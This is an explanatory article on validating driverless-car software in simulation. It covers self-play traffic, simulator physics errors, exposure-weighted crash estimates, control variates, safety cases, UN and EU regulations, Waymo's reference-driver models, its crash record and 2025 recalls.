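The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the policy had no reward for stopping when nobody was coming. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, the car had no need to give way to anyone. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

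### Traffic made of copies, rules or recordings

The Tartu policy also developed its own convention for who goes first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which two cars driven by copies of the policy would collide at an intersection or roundabout if neither slowed down. One car was on the main road, and the other was behind a stop line on a side road. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

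Copies of the policy can drive safely under this arrangement because they all follow it, but a human driver on the main road expects priority and may not brake for a car that pulls out. Pedestrians pose a similar problem. In 71% of the scenes where a simulated pedestrian was already walking over a crosswalk, the policy drove past behind them. That works with a pedestrian who follows a fixed path at a fixed speed, but a real one might hesitate or turn back.

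The earlier crowded-scene scores for a self-play policy come from BehaviorBench, a set of tests by Distelzweig and colleagues. They also ran an imitation policy through the same 1,000 scenes and tried more kinds of traffic. A policy scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 points for comfort and staying properly in its lane.

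| Tested policy | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic (IDM) | Learned imitation traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Imitation | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

Replayed cars cannot react, which should make them harder to drive among, and the rule-based planner did score lowest there. The imitation policy, however, had its best result among replayed cars, probably because the recorded drivers had left room for a car that drove as a human would. The self-play policy scored nearly twice as much as the imitation policy in self-play traffic, but almost the same among replayed humans.

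The self-play policy also had its highest rate of at-fault collisions when driving among replayed drivers. Its score dropped less on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, from 64.0 in self-play traffic to 53.1 among replayed drivers, so crowded scenes seem to make the problem worse. The tests have no traffic lights or stop signs.

Human data can reduce the problem. The 30 minutes of recorded driving that Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used cut the policy's at-fault collisions to a third when it drove among replayed humans. The data also brought the policy's pace closer to the recorded driver's, reducing the average distance ahead or behind from 13.3 metres to 5.6 metres. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate was between 2.1% and 2.8%, compared with 0.7% on randomly chosen scenes.

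Policies trained in replayed traffic had the lowest at-fault rates among replayed humans, 0.2% to 0.3%. Their rates rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. They had learned to drive among cars that never react, which prepared them well for the replay test but not for a road where other drivers respond.

None of these kinds of traffic fully reproduces how people drive. Running a policy in several kinds is still useful, because a large spread in its results warns that they may not hold on the road. A small spread is weaker evidence that they will, since all the simulated drivers may differ from people in the same way. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues leave open how far their results would hold on the road.

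### Camera images and generated worlds

Results from simulators without camera images hold on the road only if another system detects every nearby road user. Sisask and colleagues expect this to be a problem in Tartu, where walls hide some objects and detection is sometimes wrong. They plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to the training simulator.

Other simulators do produce images, and researchers have studied perception more than any other part of the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 84 dealt only with perception, 21 only with how the vehicle moves, and 15 only with how other road users behave.

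Much of this work tries to make images more realistic, which helps a safety test only if it changes what the policy does. A policy may ignore a better reflection on a parked car, but a small timing error can cause or prevent a crash. At 15 m/s, a car travels 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. Even if its images look perfect, a simulator that delivers each one a tenth of a second too early could show the car stopping a metre short of an obstacle it would hit on the road.

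Generative world models can produce a wide range of scenes, but so far there is less evidence that those scenes are accurate. Nobody can compare Waymo's tornado and elephant scenes with a real drive, because the company's cars have never recorded anything like them. Accuracy has to be tested on ordinary scenes first. A company could recreate recorded drives, run the same policy in the generated versions and count how often the outcome matched. Waymo's announcement doesn't include such a count.

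The usual measures of image quality can't replace that count, because a model can do well on them and still draw the car ahead two metres too far away. In the survey, 18 studies used such measures, comparing collections of generated images with collections of real ones through statistics such as the Fréchet inception distance.

### A car that spins faster in simulation

Errors in vehicle dynamics are easiest to see when a car is close to the limit of its grip. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180° and ends up driving forwards. The controller follows a learned schedule of steering, throttle, brake and gear commands. The researchers carried out two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper and compared them with runs in CARLA:

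| Measurement | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Average of successful simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak yaw rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The real car turned by almost the same angle as the simulated one, but more slowly. Its yaw rate (how fast the car rotates) peaked at 40°/s in the first real run, compared with 208°/s in a separate set of simulated runs under the conditions used to develop the controller.

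Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute most of this difference to speed, because the simulated car reached 12.8 m/s and the real one only 5.6 m/s. On a given curve, yaw rate is proportional to speed. Scaling the simulated 208°/s to the real car's speed gives 91°/s, which is more than twice the rate in the first real run but well below the 127.8°/s in the second. Speed therefore explains at most part of the difference. This scaling is also doubtful for a J-turn, because the car's body spins while the car keeps moving in nearly its original direction.

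The forces are a clearer sign that something is wrong with the simulation. In the runs with a yaw rate of 208°/s, sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 times gravity, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. Strong sideways acceleration should also make a car lean, but the simulated car leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

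A developer who compared only the change of heading would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. For an ordinary policy, the same kind of error could affect braking. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 29 metres to stop. If the simulator's tyres allow 10 m/s², the simulated car stops in 20 metres, so a policy could learn to follow other cars too closely.

The study also shows how a simulator can make a controller look worse than it is. The controller had a reported success rate of 90% in its original conditions, but only 16.9% of runs succeeded across 1,152 combinations of new conditions. Many of those combinations changed the controller's own settings, though, and no run succeeded when the manoeuvre started half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road. The car was probably still bouncing on its suspension, which doesn't happen to a car that has driven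 to the spot.

Developers often vary the simulated car during training so that the policy can't rely on exact physics. Sisask and colleagues changed each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% in either direction, without including the change in the policy's inputs. Before they added this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because the policies steered too much or too little. But the variation covers only the errors the developers thought of, and a 10% range would not cover a suspension that allows a tenth of the normal roll.

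### More runs don't correct a wrong exposure

Even if a simulator reproduced every situation perfectly, it could still give the wrong crash rate by producing the situations in the wrong proportions. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the failure probability as a sum over kinds of situation:

failure probability = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + eₙfₙ

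Here e is the exposure, the share of real drives in which a situation arises, and f is the probability that the policy fails in it. Suppose another car cuts in during 3% of real drives but only 1% of simulated ones. The policy crashes in one cut-in out of 1,000, and in one out of a million drives without a cut-in. Its crash rates per million drives are then

on the road: 30,000 · 0.001 + 970,000 · 0.000001 = 31

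in simulation: 10,000 · 0.001 + 990,000 · 0.000001 = 11

Cut-ins cause most of the crashes, so making them three times too rare makes the crash rate nearly three times too low. This is what a typical test would show:

| Simulated drives | Crashes | Estimated crashes per million drives | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.3 to 56 |
| 1 million | 11 | 11 | 5.5 to 20 |
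| 100 million | 1,099 | 11 | 10.3 to 11.7 |

Only the interval from the smallest test contains the true crash rate of 31. The larger tests estimate the simulator's crash rate more precisely, but that rate differs from the true one.

A developer can fix this by measuring exposure on the road. Recordings of 10,000 ordinary drives would contain about 300 cut-ins, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 6%. The developer could then use this frequency in the sum, or reweight the simulated results as in importance sampling, without running the simulation again.

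This works less well for rare situations, because the same recordings will probably not contain a situation that arises in one drive out of 100,000. Correcting the number of cut-ins also doesn't help if real drivers cut in at shorter distances than simulated ones, since the crash probability within that category will still be too low.

### Comparing near misses on the road and in simulation

A developer can check for all these errors together by comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation. Crashes are too rare for this comparison, so Zhao and colleagues use near misses in a made-up example. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The developer wants to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points.

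The difference between the measured rates has three sources:

difference = sampling error in simulation + simulator bias + sampling error on the road

The measured difference is 1.15 points. The standard error is 0.81 points for the road rate and 0.33 for the simulated one. Together they give

√(0.81² + 0.33²) = 0.88 points

A normal curve centred on the measured difference with this standard error has 83% of its area within the two-point tolerance. That is below the required 95%, so the simulator fails the test. This doesn't prove the simulator wrong, because a difference of 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88 could easily be due to chance.

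Zhao and colleagues then double the simulated scenarios to 4,000, which contain 102 near misses. The confidence rises to 91%, mostly because the simulated rate happens to move closer to the road rate, from 2.25% to 2.55%. If it had stayed at 2.25%, even an unlimited number of simulated scenarios would have raised the confidence only to 85%, because more simulation can't reduce the simulator's bias or the sampling error on the road.

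The developer then improves the simulator. It now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes. A run of 50,000 scenarios gives a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 3.0%.

That narrow interval is for the rate in the simulator. With the two-point tolerance added, the road rate could be from about 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios alone gave a range of 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulation has added almost nothing to what the developer knows about the road. A developer who keeps adjusting a simulator until it matches the same 500 scenarios may also be fitting it to chance features of those scenarios, and should check the final version against new scenarios.

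The test is too easy to pass when it is applied to crashes. A car as safe as the San Francisco ride-hail drivers would almost certainly have no crashes in 500 short road scenarios, and a simulator that never produced a crash would match that result. By the rule of three, 500 scenarios without a crash are only weak evidence about the crash rate. Zhao and colleagues warn about this problem and say that confidence in a simulator must also rest on evidence about its physical models and how it was developed.

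### Using simulated drives to sharpen a road estimate

The comparison above treats the road and simulated scenarios as two separate samples. A developer gets more out of the simulation by recreating individual road drives in it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, a standard statistical method for reducing random error. To estimate, say, the average of the closest distance to another vehicle:

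1. Drive on the road and measure the closest distance in each drive.
2. Recreate the same drives in the simulator and measure it again. These are the paired drives.
3. Simulate many more recorded drives of the same kind.
4. Combine the results:

estimate = road average + β · (simulated average of the extra drives − simulated average of the paired drives)

If the simulated distances are smaller in the paired drives than in the extra ones, the road sample probably contained more tight situations than usual, so the formula raises the estimate. The number β sets the size of the correction and depends on how closely the simulated and road results agree.

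An error that affects every simulated drive equally cancels out. If the simulator adds a metre to every distance, both simulated averages rise by a metre and their difference stays the same. A wrong exposure doesn't cancel, because the method assumes that the paired and extra drives are both random samples of the driving the developer cares about.

With n paired drives, k extra simulated drives and a correlation of ρ between the simulated and road results, the variance of the estimate is

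variance = (variance of a single road result / n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n))

A simulated drive would be as useful as a road drive if simulated and road results were perfectly correlated, and useless if they were uncorrelated.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on 138 road drives through intersections and 781 extra simulated ones. They used a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes and can show them from new camera positions. The correlation between simulated and road results was 0.995 for the closest distance to another vehicle. The combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 road drives, and a perfect simulator would have raised that to 919.

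The method gave almost no benefit in a test with a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was 0.07. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the robot's commands. This raised the correlation to 0.62, so 145 real tests could replace 200.

### Does the correlation hold for crashes?

A correlation of 0.995 sounds as if the simulator could also predict crashes, but it mostly reflects how much the drives differ from one another. From the published variance, the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres. A car may pass within a metre of another vehicle in one drive and meet nobody in the next. After the best straight-line correction, the typical error of a simulated distance is

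12 · √(1 − 0.995²) ≈ 1.2 metres

An error of 1.2 metres hardly matters for an average of about 10 metres, but it can be the difference between a near miss and a crash. The error may be smaller when cars are close together, but the correlation doesn't measure that.

Crashes themselves have to be counted as 1 or 0. A sample of 138 drives would normally contain none, and then there is no correlation to calculate. With enough drives, and if crashes are rare and equally common on the road and in simulation, the correlation is roughly the share of road crashes that also happen when the simulator recreates the drive:

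| Road crashes that also happen in simulation | Correlation | Largest possible saving in road driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 81% |

Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to estimate a fleet's death rate. A simulator that reproduced half of the fatal crashes would lower that to 6.6 billion at best. Luo and colleagues say their method covers averages, and they leave measures of the worst outcomes, such as CVaR, for future work.

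The share of real failures that a simulator reproduces would therefore be one of the most useful figures a developer could publish. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend collecting it by running matched sets of simulated and physical tests. They want researchers to use these tests to measure and report both false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and false alarms, when it fails only in simulation.

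A simulator can agree with track tests in most cases and still miss most of the real failures. Suppose a car fails 10 of 1,000 track tests and 10 of the 1,000 matching simulated tests, but only two tests fail in both. The failure rates are identical and the results agree in 98.4% of the tests, but the simulator has missed eight of the ten real failures.

Published research rarely allows this comparison. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 132 compared simulated and real results directly, but only 34 reported any safety outcome and only 26 reported collisions. The survey covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies may have better unpublished evidence. Matched crashes are also hard to collect, because researchers can't deliberately crash cars on public roads to check a simulator. In 13 of the studies, researchers worked on the realism of simulated crash scenarios, sometimes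 by reconstructing real accidents. A reconstruction can show whether the simulator reproduces a known crash, but most recorded crashes involve human drivers, and a learned policy may crash for different reasons.

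## How simulation evidence is used in deciding to deploy

No simulator reproduces every road crash, so developers combine simulated results with track tests, road driving and engineering analysis. They usually present this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) traces the idea to British rules for railways and defence equipment that predate self-driving cars.

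### Claims, arguments and evidence

The main claim in a safety case for a driverless car is usually that the car poses no unreasonable risk of harm. The developer divides this claim into narrower ones until each links directly to evidence, as *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) explains.

Suppose one of the narrower claims is that the car crashes in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cut-ins. The evidence is a run of 300,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash. By the rule of three, this is enough to support the claim with 95% confidence, but only in the simulator. The argument that it also holds on the road needs several assumptions, and each assumption needs its own evidence:

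| Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Simulated drivers cut in at realistic distances and speeds | Measurements of recorded cut-ins |
| The simulated car brakes and steers like the real one | The same manoeuvres on a test track |
| Real sensors detect the other car as early as simulated ones | Detection times from road logs |
| The simulator counts every crash as a crash | Human review of runs that it marked as clean |
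| The tested software is the software on the road | A repeat of the test after each change |

A result can still be useful when an assumption fails. If the simulator reproduces only half of the crashes that would happen on the road, the same 300,000 runs still show that the car crashes in fewer than 1 in 50,000 cut-ins, but the developer has to know that fraction to calculate the limit.

### Unknown hazards and scenario coverage

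ISO 21448 is one of three standards that deal with situations a developer may have overlooked. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't detect a pedestrian against the sun. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazards and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

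ISO 34502 gives a method for building test scenarios from disturbances in perception, traffic and vehicle control. It concentrates on crashes that a developer could reasonably foresee and that a competent, careful driver could prevent. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, is a standard for the safety case. It lists topics the case must address, including unknown hazards, and requires developers to keep checking their assumptions after deployment. It doesn't require a particular crash rate or number of test miles.

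Testing every scenario on a list doesn't show how much risk remains. Zhao and colleagues point out that coverage measures which situations a developer has tried, which doesn't translate into a probability of crashing. They cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a thousand such faults would prevent one failure every five years, no better than fixing a single fault that causes failures that often.

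They therefore consider scenario tests better for finding faults, and tests drawn from ordinary driving better for deciding whether a car is ready. They allow exceptions, such as when the developer knows how often each scenario arises.

### What regulators require of simulation

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully automated driving. They consist of a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law, and a UN regulation for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests, write a safety case and monitor their vehicles after deployment. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

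A manufacturer therefore can't rely on simulation alone, but the rules don't specify how good the results must be. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the safety case as an alternative to a single performance threshold. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes drafts that rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

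UN Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

United Nations rules for driver-assistance systems, which leave a person responsible for the driving, already include physical test specifications and separate principles for judging virtual tools. Under UN and EU rules, a simulator's credibility depends on five things: what it can do, how closely it matches measurements, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are properly trained, and whether it suits the particular claim. One good match with measurements isn't enough, as in the J-turn experiment, where CARLA reproduced the angle the car turned through but not the forces on it.

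In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. Manufacturers may use simulated results if they show that their simulation tools are credible, but approval also involves physical tests.

The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't require simulated tests of driving software. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft to help form the government's position. An outline that NHTSA submitted to a UN working group in October, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, but only as proposals. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and NHTSA moved in 2026 to renew that requirement for three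 years in a reduced form.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations. A developer needs an exact model of what such a driver would do to test a car against one in simulation. Waymo has published two such models.

### Reconstructed crashes and the attentive driver

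Waymo's first model, NIEON, represents a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo (2022) introduced it to model when such a driver would react to a hazard and what evasive action they would take. The company uses it in Collision Avoidance Testing (Waymo, 2022), a set of tests in which another road user creates the danger, for instance by running a red light or suddenly changing lanes.

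In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. In simulation, they replaced the driver who had to respond to the danger, first with Waymo's software and then with the NIEON model.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
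| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software prevented only two more collisions than the attentive driver, which is weak evidence that it would avoid more crashes in general. The difference in injury risk is more informative. The software left 7% of the original risk, compared with 16% for the attentive driver, and its risk was lower in every case. NIEON is also a demanding comparison, because no real driver is always attentive.

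The choice of crashes limits what this test can reveal, because in every case a human driver had failed. A policy might handle all 16 better than a person and still fail in a situation that people find easy, and such situations rarely appear in records of fatal human crashes. Scanlon and colleagues also separate avoiding a collision from avoiding the conflict that leads to it. These simulations start after the conflict has begun, so they can't show whether the software drives in a way that prevents conflicts.

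### The 2026 reference driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a second model, ReD, short for Reference Driver. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also chooses between braking and swerving, updates its choice as the situation develops and can slow down before a conflict begins. The research behind it is in Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver repeats four steps:

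1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image and from how fast the image grows, known as looming. It can't perceive looming below a certain threshold.
2. It predicts several paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that follow traffic rules, but once the vehicle breaks a rule, the model gives more weight to further violations.
3. It measures how badly its current plan fits the expected future, and adds up this "surprise" over time. It makes a completely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.
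4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the one with the best balance of avoiding or softening a collision, keeping a safe distance, staying in its lane and driving smoothly. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

For a vehicle straight ahead, looming is approximately

looming = vehicle width · closing speed / distance²

A car 1.8 metres wide and closing at 10 m/s produces looming of 0.0018 radians per second at 100 metres and 0.0072 at 50 metres. Halving the distance quadruples the looming, so the model reacts late to distant braking even though it has no fixed reaction time.

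Schumann and colleagues adjusted the simulated driver's settings by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, one where a car ahead braked suddenly and one where an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane. They then used the same settings for a third situation, in which a car at an intersection failed to yield. Success there is better evidence than a close match in the first two, because the settings had not been adjusted to fit it. But three situations are a small part of driving, the other vehicle never reacted to the simulated driver, and the researchers wrote the traffic norms separately for each situation.

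The reference driver's settings determine how strict the benchmark is. At 15 m/s, a reference driver that starts braking 0.3 seconds later travels another 4.5 metres at full speed, so a tested car can look better because the reference driver reacts slowly. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, which lets other researchers examine this effect. ReD also runs without human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios instead of 16.

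### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo compares its system with a reference driver as one part of its decision to deploy. It also checks every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the operation of the service. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes a further review of the safety case, called the Case Credibility Assessment. Reviewers work down from the main claim to check the argument, and up from the test results to check the evidence.

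A simulated drive is useful evidence for or against a release only if a person or program judges it correctly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI critic that looks for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving in millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo presents the critic as a way to stop the driving software from "grading its own homework", though Waymo builds both. A critic can also miss the same mistakes as the policy. In the Tartu experiments, the simulator's rule for red lights missed violations that CARLA counted.

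The car also has a separate validation layer, which checks each planned path for collisions, traffic violations and breaches of physical limits, and can reject it. Simulating the learned policy alone would therefore not measure the crash rate of the complete vehicle.

Waymo's safety hub doesn't give the numerical thresholds for approval, so an outsider can't tell how bad a simulated result would have to be to stop a release, or whether a good average could make up for a rare severe crash. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a later check that uses road data to monitor whether cars meet the metrics on which the company based its approval.

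### The road record

Waymo compares its crashes over the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three columns of figures below come from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are calculated from the counts, with the human rate treated as exact:

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
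|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row has the largest reduction, but also the widest interval because it is based on three crashes. Waymo determines this category from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. One more serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%, so the reduction would still be large if a few reports were missing.

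The totals include crashes that someone else caused. Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. There were also 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected, and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar streets, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way. It can't adjust for the time of day with the available mileage data.

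This comparison shows how the cars affect safety relative to present-day driving, but not whether they are safer than a sober professional driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that comes closer to the latter comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

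Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that caused an injury.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Any of the three crashes in the most serious category could have been fatal. The following limits show what each possible number of deaths would imply, with 95% confidence:

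| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The US average was 1.19 in 2024. A record with no deaths would therefore be just enough to show a below-average rate, but a single death would make the result inconclusive.

The national average is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison is limited to city streets. In addition, Waymo's rates count crashed vehicles, while national totals count crashes. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the crashed-vehicle rate was 1.8 times the crash rate. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is.

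RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles applies to a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers. A larger improvement takes much less driving to prove. If Waymo's death rate were 80% below the national average, 530 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Over that distance, about 6.3 deaths would be expected at the national rate and about 1.3 at Waymo's, and Waymo would need to have two or fewer. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that distance by the end of September 2027.

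Even then, the result would be an average over many software versions. Waymo treats the road record as a check on its approval process and relies on the safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

### Failures that reached the road

NHTSA's recall records for 2025 include several faults that reached public roads despite the companies' testing. In May, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars that could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. The same month, Zoox recalled 270 robotaxis after one crashed in Las Vegas. The robotaxis' software could wrongly predict the movement of a car that approached slowly from the side and then stopped. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. In all three cases, the remedy was a software update.

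These recalls show that the faults got through the whole approval process, but not where the process failed. The simulator may never have produced a stopped school bus, or it may have produced one that the car handled correctly, or reviewers may have seen the fault and underestimated it. Each explanation would call for a different correction.

The school-bus problem also proved hard to fix. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from sensor data to driving, makes bad habits hard to remove, though Waymo describes its own system as more than a single network. The case shows that a developer can't assume added training data has fixed a fault. The developer has to test the new version, including in situations that differ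 from the retraining examples.

### Does a low crash rate settle the question?

A car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the manoeuvre usually adds nothing to the injury rate, even though a child could have been crossing. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem whether or not anyone gets hurt, because good luck won't last as a fleet grows. By this standard, a low crash rate doesn't excuse dangerous behaviour that the developer knows about.

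Koopman also objects to giving the software all the credit, because he considers Waymo's remote human assistants essential to safety. A car can request their help when it is uncertain what to do. For this to work, the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid mistakes. A simulation that leaves out the assistants, or models them as always answering correctly and at once, tests a different system from the one on the road.

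Waymo replies that remote assistance has been part of its design from the start and that an outside audit found it consistent with industry best practice. Its crash figures also cover the whole service, including crashes that follow a bad answer from a remote assistant or happen because a car has stopped in the road. This reply is convincing for the conditions in which Waymo has already driven, but less so for a new city or a much larger fleet.

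Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between deploying self-driving cars slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, deploying earlier prevented more harm. But the model assumes the cars are already safer than human drivers, which a developer has to establish before deployment. Waymo's injury record now supports that assumption for its own service, though not for other companies' cars.

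The benefit also depends on what the driverless miles replace, because a trip that nobody would otherwise have made adds some risk, however safe the car is. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose.

The dispute is hardest to resolve for events that affect many cars at once. Koopman gives the example of a power cut, after which many robotaxis may need help at the same time. If each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of an assistant's time and 50 assistants are on duty, the last car waits about 20 minutes. An average over hundreds of millions of ordinary miles provides almost no information about that situation. A developer can simulate it, but only by including the assistants, the communication network and the whole fleet, as well as each car's driving policy.
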